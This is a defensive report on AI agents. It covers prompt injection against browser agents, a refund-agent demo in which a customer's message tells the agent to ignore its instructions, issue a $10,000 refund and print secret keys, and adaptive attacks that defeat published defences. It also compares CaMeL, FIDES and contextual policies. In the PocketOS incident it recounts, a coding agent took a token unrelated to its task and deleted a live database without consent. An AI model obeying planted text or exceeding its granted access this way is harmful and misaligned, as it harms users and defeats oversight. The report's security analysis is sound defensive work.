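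Google described the defences again in an August post for companies that use Chrome, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). The critic, the limits on sites and the bounty were still in place. Chrome now labels pages the agent visited in the background as agent actions in the browsing history, which helps users and investigators tell them from the user's own visits. Companies that pay for Chrome's premium version can make agents, as well as employees, follow their rules against copying sensitive data. Berschadski doesn't say whether Chrome now tracks the read-only set.

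Berschadski's account is more confident than Parker's, although he mentions no change that would justify the added confidence. Parker wrote that the agent would try to pause before a consequential action. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action", which would be true only if Chrome recognised every such action.

The best independent evidence comes from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, it presented attacks on the browser agents in Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and on Anthropic's Claude extension. The attacks used ordinary material such as calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

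Zenity made Gemini in Chrome delete virtual machines that a user rented from Amazon's cloud service. Chrome still did best of the five, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. Zenity couldn't get it to touch files on the user's computer and struggled to make it open a malicious address, whereas Zenity's attack on Comet took over a whole PC. Google was also the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw Zenity reported, and it paid a $1,000 bounty.

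SC Media doesn't report how often the attacks worked or which of Chrome's layers failed. The result on malicious addresses fits Parker's emphasis on a fixed check of addresses, although other defences might explain it. The deletion is more troubling because Díaz and colleagues gave deleting large amounts of data as an example of an action that needs a person's explicit consent. Either Chrome didn't ask for consent or asking didn't prevent the deletion.

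Chrome's layers are also designed for attacks that arrive through a web page. In November 2025 Gal Weizman, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a flaw that let a malicious browser extension insert code into the Gemini panel. According to The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026), an attacker could then have used the victim's camera and microphone, taken screenshots of any site and read local files. The critic would not have helped, because the attacker's code didn't need to manipulate a model. Google fixed the flaw in early January, before launching auto browse. In September, however, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that extensions could still manipulate agents in Chrome and several other browsers.

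### A $149 order and a $10,000 refund

An agent with one narrow job is easier to protect with rules. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer service agent that Google released as a demonstration on 17 August. It reads a customer's request, writes a short program to work out any deductions, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt.

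In the example attack, a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a program that prints the computer's environment variables, where developers often store secret keys. Saboo and Dong put three controls outside the model rather than telling it never to refund more than the order total, because an injection can override that instruction.

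The agent's programs run in a sandbox with no network connection and a five-second time limit. A program that prints the environment variables there outputs only the sandbox's own, which don't include the agent's keys.

The agent also signs every database entry with its own cryptographic key. If an intruder changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit flags the entry. The signature doesn't help if the customer persuades the agent to issue the larger refund, because the agent will give that entry a valid signature.

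The control that does stop the $10,000 refund is a gateway, which works like a small policy engine. It checks messages before they reach the model and commands before they reach the database. In Saboo and Dong's code, the gateway blocks a message if it contains any of six phrases typical of such attacks. Their own example attack contains none of them, so it would reach the model. It words the usual command to ignore instructions slightly differently and omits the cents that appear in the listed amount.

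The refund fails later, because the gateway blocks any command to update an order unless the command contains "149.00". Both checks are deterministic, but this one is stronger because a command to refund $10,000 has to include the amount, whereas an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

Even the second check is crude, since it searches for characters instead of comparing numbers. A refund of $10,149.00 would pass, because "10149.00" ends in the required characters. A refund of $134.10, the amount due after a 10 per cent restocking fee, would fail, although calculating such deductions is part of the agent's job. The tests that Saboo and Dong supply for this rule cover only $149 and $10,000, so the code passes them.

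This is demonstration code, and a real system would look up the order's price and compare the two figures. But the errors show that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be unreliable. Díaz and colleagues recommend variant analysis, or testing variations on known attacks as well as the attacks themselves. Testing a few other amounts would have found both mistakes.

### Harm inside permitted sites

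The refund gateway can check an amount against a particular order, but Chrome's origin sets work at the level of whole sites, so they do little to stop a harmful action on a site the task requires. If a user asks the agent to look at her bill in Amazon's cloud console, the origin set has to include the console. An instruction planted in something the agent reads there could then make it delete a virtual machine without leaving the site.

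The same applies to sites where many people publish. All forms on Google Forms share an origin, including those that attackers make, so if a user lets the agent fill in her club's registration form, the origin check also allows it to fill in an attacker's form.

Data can also leak between two permitted sites. Parker's design lets information from the readable sites reach only the writable ones, which limits such leaks but doesn't prevent them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these leaks in five agentic browsers, not including Chrome. In each run, an agent did a task on a site containing invented private information, such as a bank account, and then an unrelated task on a second site where the researchers had planted an instruction. When the second site was a form the attacker controlled, ChatGPT Atlas copied the private details into it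 in 29 of 30 runs.

They also found leaks without an attacker. They embedded a page of private data as a frame in another site's page, then asked an open-source browser's agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. The private data leaked to the other site every time. Chrome withholds frames from irrelevant sites to prevent this sort of mistake. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted instruction, they saw no leaks.

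Their remedy is to label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label when the agent rewrites the data. The software asks the user before the agent puts the data on a site with a different origin. This reduced the leaks in their tests to zero and slowed the browser by about 2 to 6 per cent. It is more precise than a list of permitted sites because it can distinguish a bank balance from a shirt size. However, it would also ask about legitimate transfers between sites, which are much of what people want from such an agent. In Parker's example, the agent collects a recipe's ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

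Chrome's frame check can't always tell which site a piece of text came from. Many pages load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, and these scripts can write text directly into the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that the browser attributes this text to the site itself, so Chrome's check doesn't hide it. The paper traced which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages, and found that the browser credited 58.7 per cent of the outside companies' elements to the site the user was visiting.

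Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, gives the model one element of the page at a time. The text of a review can then influence what the agent does with that review, but not whether it clicks the button beside it. Software outside the model checks that the element permits the proposed action and asks the user before the agent acts on anything from an outside company. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8 per cent of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1 per cent for a conventional planner. Those that got past INTACT's planner could do no more than trigger a request for the user's consent. Iqbal didn't run the attacks against Chrome, whose critic and classifier would presumably have stopped some of them.

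INTACT's isolation disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks. Iqbal tested attacks on a single page, so the results don't cover slower attacks that build up over several pages. He also trusts everything a site's own server delivers, and that often includes customer reviews, which carried the attack in the T-shirt example. INTACT would still keep a review from steering the agent to another button, but it would treat the review's text as trusted.

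### The critic's blind spots

Chrome relies on the critic to catch harm inside permitted sites, but the critic's isolation makes this difficult. Suppose the planted review contains an instruction to choose a shirt that comes with a monthly subscription. If the metadata shows only that the agent is about to click a button on the shop's page, the action seems to serve the user's goal. The critic would need the button's label to detect the problem, but the shop or a seller wrote that label, and an attacker could write one too. Parker accepts that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that its job is easier, since it only has to approve or reject.

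Parker claims that web content can't poison the critic "directly", but it might do so indirectly, because the planner reads the page before proposing an action. If the action is to type a message, the message may paraphrase the attacker's text. He doesn't give the metadata details that determine how much of that text reaches the critic.

Google made a different choice for a Gemini agent that browses and runs code in the cloud instead of in the user's own browser. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a checker that compares each consequential action with the user's request and the steps taken so far. It runs even if the user has told Gemini always to allow a tool. With the earlier steps, the checker can detect when a harmless-looking click completes a suspicious sequence. But more of its input may come from untrusted pages, depending on how Google records those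 steps.

Both of Chrome's models are also built on Gemini, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose planted instructions mislead the planner in 10 cases out of 100, and the critic misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors were independent, one attack in 100 would get past both. But the attacks that mislead the planner are probably the more plausible ones, which are also more likely to mislead the critic. If the critic misses half of those, five attacks in 100 succeed. Google could estimate the true figure by counting how often the critic vetoes an action after a planted instruction has misled the planner, and its automated testing should produce that data. Using another company's model as the critic might reduce the shared errors, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

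The agent and the critic can both misunderstand a request even when there is no attacker. If a user asks the agent to message Mike and it picks the wrong Mike, the critic receives a proposed action that matches the request, because the message is addressed to someone called Mike. No site involved is off limits, and the page contains no injection for the classifier to find. Only the pause before sending could catch the mistake.

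## Experiments that put enforcement outside the model: CaMeL, FIDES and contextual policies

Chrome's critic is one model checking another, so it protects users only as well as models resist attack. Several teams have measured that resistance and found it poor. Three designs from Google and Microsoft, all published in the first half of 2025, use ordinary software for the decisive check instead.

### How well models resist on their own

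Researchers often measure resistance to prompt injection with AgentDojo, a set of test tasks released in 2024 that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, count 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment. AgentDojo also has 36 injection tasks, in which planted text is meant to make the agent do something for an attacker. Testers pair a user task with an injection task and record how often the agent completes each.

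Google DeepMind tested Gemini without the guardrails that surround it in Google's products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation containing an attacker's text. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The researchers tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, including spotlighting, classifiers and a warning at the end of the prompt not to disclose private information. They tested each defence against three kinds of attack, first using versions developed against an undefended model and then versions adapted to the defence. The adapted version did as well as the original or better in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack.

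Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks. The success rate of the strongest attack fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent for email, but only from 100 to 94.6 per cent for the calendar, a tool missing from the training examples. Adding the warning cut the calendar figure to 6.2 per cent, but an attacker who reached 1,000 people in the same position would still succeed with about 62 of them. The warning also forbids disclosures that a user might want. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than it would against a longer attack.

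A set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. Testing with only these older attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far safer than the adapted attacks showed it to be. Shi and colleagues call training against attacks necessary but insufficient, and recommend combining it with protections outside the model.

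Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 defences published by other researchers, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. All of them failed. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. With spotlighting, which both Google and Microsoft use, as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

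These tests gave attackers ample computing power and a choice of methods, so they show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary one would. Seven people worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. Five of Nasr's team had also worked on CaMeL, one of the designs that take the decision away from the model.

### CaMeL writes the program before it opens the notes

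Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL handles this request. A "privileged" model receives only the user's words and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any software opens the notes:

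1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have a second model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Have the second model extract the document's name.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to the address.

The second, "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program requests, such as an email address. An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that deletes anything. Chrome gives less protection here because its planner reads the page and only the critic is shielded from it.

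Willison had proposed this pair of models in 2023. The DeepMind team found a flaw in his version: planted text can lead the quarantined model to return a thief's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the document to the thief. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the record. The DeepMind team calls these records capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant access to it.

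Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call's arguments and their records. A policy for email might require a trusted recipient. Bob's address came from notes that other people can edit, so the software would ask the user to approve the address unless it was on her trusted list. A policy can also check that the recipient is allowed to read the document. Christoph Kern, who co-wrote Google's agent paper, also co-wrote the CaMeL paper. The design resembles his work on database commands because the software tracks where text came from without interpreting the text.

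CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a step to the program and that no tool call can use data in a way its policy forbids. Both guarantees hold however persuasive the text is, because neither depends on a model recognising an attack. They do require an honest request from the user, accurate records, a sound interpreter and policies that forbid the right things.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found a much larger drop in task completion when they ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two newer models. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 on MiMo-v2.5 with its policy checks off, but 18 of 48 on each model with them on. They also cite a test of AgentDojo's Slack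 tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its checks on.

Sixteen tasks are too few to give a precise rate (the 95 per cent interval for the 18 runs is about 11 to 64 per cent), and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system. But the cause of the drop is fairly clear. Several banking tasks involve reading a file and acting on it, and the policies forbid payments based on a file that an outsider could have altered.

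AgentDojo understates how useful CaMeL's policy checks are, because nobody wrote its attacks with CaMeL in mind. Without the checks, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with them none did. But about two-thirds of the banking attacks require an action that the program would never contain. An attacker who knew the design would instead try to change a value, such as Bob's address, which only the policy checks can stop. Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed attacks also make weak defences look strong.

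CaMeL has other drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt. The privileged model also has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so developers must document every output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, treats this as a modest job done once for each set of tools. Planning ahead is harder when the agent operates a computer through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found the approach workable there, but the planner has to anticipate what the screen might show, and it does worse when the request doesn't describe the starting point.

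CaMeL is also limited because its policies examine one call at a time, when it is about to run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team's agent that needs approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If the program omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after a long and expensive investigation. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole program before anything runs and gives the model feedback on what to repair. One of its rules forbids messages to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, so the extension could reject the program for Bob before any software opened the notes.

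CaMeL's interpreter can have faults of its own. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat it as trusted, which could happen in any program that assembles a message from parts. They also describe a subtler leak. In a simplified version, a program sets a flag to "rich" and resets it if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset line never runs, so the flag never gets the "secret" label. A later line can then email an outsider if the flag still reads "rich", and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can't write the program would need luck to benefit from this, but it shows that enforcement in code depends on that code being correct. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their own interpreter rules out this class of fault. *Operationalizing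 CaMeL* (2025) had already recommended replacing Python with a language designed for security.

### FIDES labels the data and checks the labels

Microsoft's design, FIDES, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one step at a time, but controls what the model sees. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Anna, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read the document, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

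For the request about Bob, the planning model requests the notes. They are untrusted, so the software stores them in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner uses a quarantined model to extract the address and the document's name, and these also go into variables. It then fetches the document and requests an email, with variable names in place of the address and attachment. The software fills in the real values and checks the labels before sending the email.

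One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of that action. Developers can extend it to particular arguments, for example by requiring that an email's recipient, but not its message, come from a trusted source. The policy would then block the email if Bob's address appeared only in the notes, and allow it if the user had typed the address. Another policy requires that every recipient be allowed to read what the agent sends, which would stop a thief from receiving the document even if the agent had the wrong address.

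The planner sometimes needs information from hidden data, such as whether the notes mention a document. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner the answer. A policy can allow this because a single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction. If the planner read the notes directly, its whole conversation would become untrusted and the software would block its later consequential actions.

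Costa and colleagues prove that labelled data can't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. The proof doesn't cover indirect leaks. If an agent writes to Bob only when the notes mention a merger, anyone who sees that Bob got a message learns something about the merger. Preventing such leaks would rule out most visible actions once the agent had read anything secret. The proof also assumes that tool descriptions are honest, which was false in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA recounts. FIDES treats the agent's final answer as harmless unless developers add a check on it, although EchoLeak stole data through the way an answer was displayed.

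Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner, meaning the ordinary agent with checks. That is the gap between the last two columns, averaged over the four environments. FIDES completes 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no protection. Some of the loss occurs because the model often mishandled the variables. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering, FIDES's lead over the basic planner doubled to 16 per cent.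 The rest of the loss comes from tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. These make up more than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the workspace tasks.

Without checks, the ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, by the researchers' count after they removed cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly. With checks, both the ordinary agent and FIDES carried out none. The labels and policies therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks.

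### Policies written for one task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) leaves the agent's planner unchanged and limits what it can do. For each request, a separate model writes a policy that applies only to that task. This model receives the request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's contacts and file names, but not the contents of any file or email. For Bob's document, the policy might allow one email, from the user to Bob's address, and forbid deletions, with a written reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against the policy. The planner reads the notes in full and may follow an instruction in them, but the code would block an email to a thief because the policy allows only Bob's address.

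This works if Bob is among the contacts. If his address appears only in the notes, the policy model has no access to it, so it must either allow more addresses, such as any at the company, or block the email and leave the user to approve it. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and give a harder example, a request to carry out whatever tasks a manager's email contains.

Contextual policies offer a narrower guarantee than CaMeL or FIDES. If the developer chose the trusted information well, no action runs outside the policy for the task, but the policy itself may be wrong. Whether it is right depends on how well a model understands the user's preferences and ordinary office norms.

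Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 file and email tasks of their own rather than on AgentDojo, so the results can't be compared with the others. The agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with a policy written for each task. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletions and none under one that banned every change. To test security, they planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. The task policies blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to do what her urgent emails requested. A single planted email is weak evidence compared with the 144 pairings of a task with an attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks alone.

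The design is nonetheless the basis of Google Cloud's semantic policy engine, part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst, where Bagdasarian teaches. In the research version, a model writes the rules and code applies them, which is why Tsai and Bagdasarian can claim that prompt injection doesn't affect enforcement. Google's engine may work differently. If it uses a model to interpret its plain-language rules, an attacker could mislead that model unless Google keeps untrusted text away from it. The university's notice doesn't describe how the engine makes decisions or include test results.

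### What the guarantees leave out

The three designs handle a planted instruction well. They do much less about notes that are simply wrong:

| What goes wrong | CaMeL | FIDES | Contextual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes contain an instruction to delete files | The program has no such step | The planner never sees the instruction | The policy forbids deletion |
| The notes give a thief's address as Bob's | Blocked, or the user decides | Blocked if the policy requires a trusted recipient | Blocked if the policy names Bob's real address |
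| The notes name the wrong document, which Bob may read | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| The agent opens the notes of the wrong meeting | Sent | Sent | Sent |

Suppose a colleague edits the notes so that Bob appears to have asked for the old price list instead of the new one. The text contains no instruction, and each step is what the user requested. Bob is allowed to read both lists, so all the checks pass. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends on. A stricter policy could require every argument to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could not use the notes.

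Garby and colleagues ran into this problem with their own system, Randori. Like CaMeL, it plans before it reads, but the planning model can also declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data. With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, and it resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the same task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to accept untrusted data in advance, Randori blocked the attack but also blocked the legitimate payment.

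The request about Bob has the same structure. The user said that his address was in the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can influence where the document goes. A system that follows her instruction will accept a false address, while one that checks with her first will interrupt her even when the address is correct. The CaMeL paper places the payment case outside the attacks that the system is meant to stop. That is a fair limit for a security proof, but invoice fraud works the same way, and it also succeeds against people.

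Enforcement outside the model also can't prevent mistakes about what the user meant, as Costa and colleagues found in one of their runs. AgentDojo includes a task in which the agent should change the user's password if it notices a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates of the user's payments, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It treated one large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking its description. The benchmark counted this as a success and the agent had violated no policy, but a real user might have recognised the payment as her rent.

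The policies can also be wrong. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example of a policy their model wrote for a request to answer urgent work emails. It allows a reply only if the subject line contains "urgent" in lower case, so it would block a reply to an email headed "Server down", or even "URGENT". The agent receives the reason for each refusal and can satisfy the rule by adding the word to the subject line, but an agent misled by an attacker could do the same.

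The labels in FIDES can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might relabel a document as trusted after running it through an injection classifier, but they warn that this could weaken the guarantee. It would expose FIDES to the classifier's errors, which the system was designed to avoid depending on.

CaMeL relies on its users to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Willison praised it as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees without adding more AI, but this requirement made him uneasy because, after two decades in application security, he still struggled with the permission rules for Amazon's cloud. He also worried about approval fatigue, noting that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. In Garby and colleagues' rerun, the checks caused about three in every ten banking runs to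 fail. If a product turned each of those refusals into a question, it would often ask the user whether to pay an account named in a file, and she would have to confirm the account from another source to answer properly.

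## A deleted database examined by threat modelling and by accident analysis

CaMeL, FIDES and contextual policies protect against planted text much better than against an agent's own mistakes. On 24 April 2026 an agent mistakenly deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. No attacker took part, so the case tests how much security methods can find without one and what accident analysis can add.

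### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. His company was using Cursor, a programming agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds.

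PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that he hadn't known it could also delete storage. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

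Railway still had the data because it also keeps off-site disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the company's interface. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic at the time (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

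Crane wrote that he had given Cursor explicit safety rules, but the only rule about destructive actions that he quotes bans destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, although a human colleague would probably have understood that the rule's intent covered it. The rule appears in the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent also wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the conversation in front of it, and that agents can be sycophantic. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the command it sent is a much better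 record of what it did.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complained that customers couldn't limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Apart from a separate system for outside apps, he describes no way to limit which operations a token can perform. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live site, a token limited to the production environment (the live system) might still have been able to delete the production database, so Crane's complaint about operations seems justified.

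A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software companies, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that exceed their instructions, cites a record according to which the agent deleted entries for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. In October 2025 Replit (2025) announced that it would keep deleted databases for seven days so that customers could restore them.

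### What a threat model finds

A threat modeller would draw the route from the developer's machine to Railway's storage and apply Microsoft's STRIDE categories at each step. Anyone who read the file could take the token (information disclosure), then use it to act as the account's owner (spoofing) and do far more than change domains (elevation of privilege). One command could then destroy the live data and make the backups inaccessible (tampering and denial of service). Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request like one from a developer's script, so Railway's records alone might not have shown who sent it (repudiation).

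These findings are useful because keeping the token out of the file, limiting what the token could do or delaying the deletion would each have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption. The first two are standard security advice.

The modeller struggles to say who would do this. The natural answer is an intruder who has broken into a developer's computer, and a small company might reasonably decide that it faced more pressing threats. The agent ran on PocketOS's side of the trust boundary with a developer's permission, so a diagram would probably show it as part of the developer's equipment. STRIDE doesn't lead an engineer to consider a trusted tool that deletes storage to get past a login error. Its categories also cover only the damage, so they wouldn't draw attention to the day and a half in which PocketOS didn't know whether anyone could recover its data.

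Google's three principles fit this case better, because the paper's definition of a rogue action doesn't require an attacker. The paper requires explicit consent before a large deletion, and neither Cursor nor Railway's API asked for it. Yet Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. The principle of limited powers forbids an agent from raising its own privileges, which this agent in effect did by picking up a credential nobody had given it. A policy engine might have missed this, because the agent used a general-purpose tool for running commands, as Claude Code did when it leaked secrets through `ping`. Observable actions, the third principle, helped Crane reconstruct events, but no reviewer could have stepped in within nine seconds.

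The principles depend on someone knowing which actions are irreversible. Owners had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard, but deletion through the API took effect immediately. A developer who knew only the dashboard would have labelled the action reversible and let the agent perform it. Díaz and colleagues want developers to describe the effects of every action, but they offer no procedure for discovering such differences.

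### Looking for the part that failed

The most familiar engineering procedure of this kind is failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part and is the basis of Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy. At PocketOS, the parts include the token, Railway's API, the backups and the agent.

Three of these four parts worked. The token gave access, and the API carried out an authenticated command. The backups were deleted with the volume, which according to Crane is what Railway's documentation said would happen. The only obvious failure to record is that the agent deleted the wrong volume. The obvious remedy is a more reliable model, but Crane was already using the one he considered the best on sale.

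Failure mode and effects analysis suits a pump whose seal wears out, but it is a poor way to find accidents caused by interactions between parts that all work as designed. A careful analyst could stretch the method by listing "API lacks a confirmation step" as a design failure, but she would need to have already noticed that the missing step matters. It matters only in combination with a token that is too powerful, an agent that searches for credentials, and backups that are deleted along with the original.

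### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of that sort. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken components. Engineers use STPA in aviation and for self-driving vehicles.

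The accident analysis begins with the losses that the people involved want to avoid. At PocketOS these would include rental firms being unable to serve their customers and the permanent loss of bookings. The analysis then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the company has live data but no copy it can restore, and another is that software changes the live system while the people responsible think it is confined to staging. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that engineers can get safety constraints by inverting the hazards, and can add "if-then" constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. The first hazard becomes a rule that no single command may remove the live data and every copy the company can restore. The if-then constraint would be that if data does disappear,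 the customer can find out within an hour whether a copy exists.

Then the engineers draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Each controller acts on some picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong:

| Controller | What it controlled | What its actions assumed | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and his staff | The agent and the credentials on their machines | The token could only change domains | A warning when Railway issued the token |
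| The agent | Files, commands and, once it had the token, Railway's API | The volume belonged to staging, if its later reply is right | A response naming the environments that used the volume |
| Railway's API | Volumes and their backups | Whoever held a valid token meant what they requested | Any check that the owner wanted a live database deleted |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the developers in the case, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. It includes Railway's API among the systems involved, but does not list Railway as a developer or deployer. In the control structure, Railway is a controller like the others and makes its own choices about tokens, delays and backups.

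The engineers now go through each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How a control action can be unsafe | At PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it creates a hazard | The agent deletes a volume that holds live data |
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | Railway's API doesn't hold the deletion for 48 hours |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the volume before checking what uses it |
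| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The domain token stays valid when nobody is changing domains |

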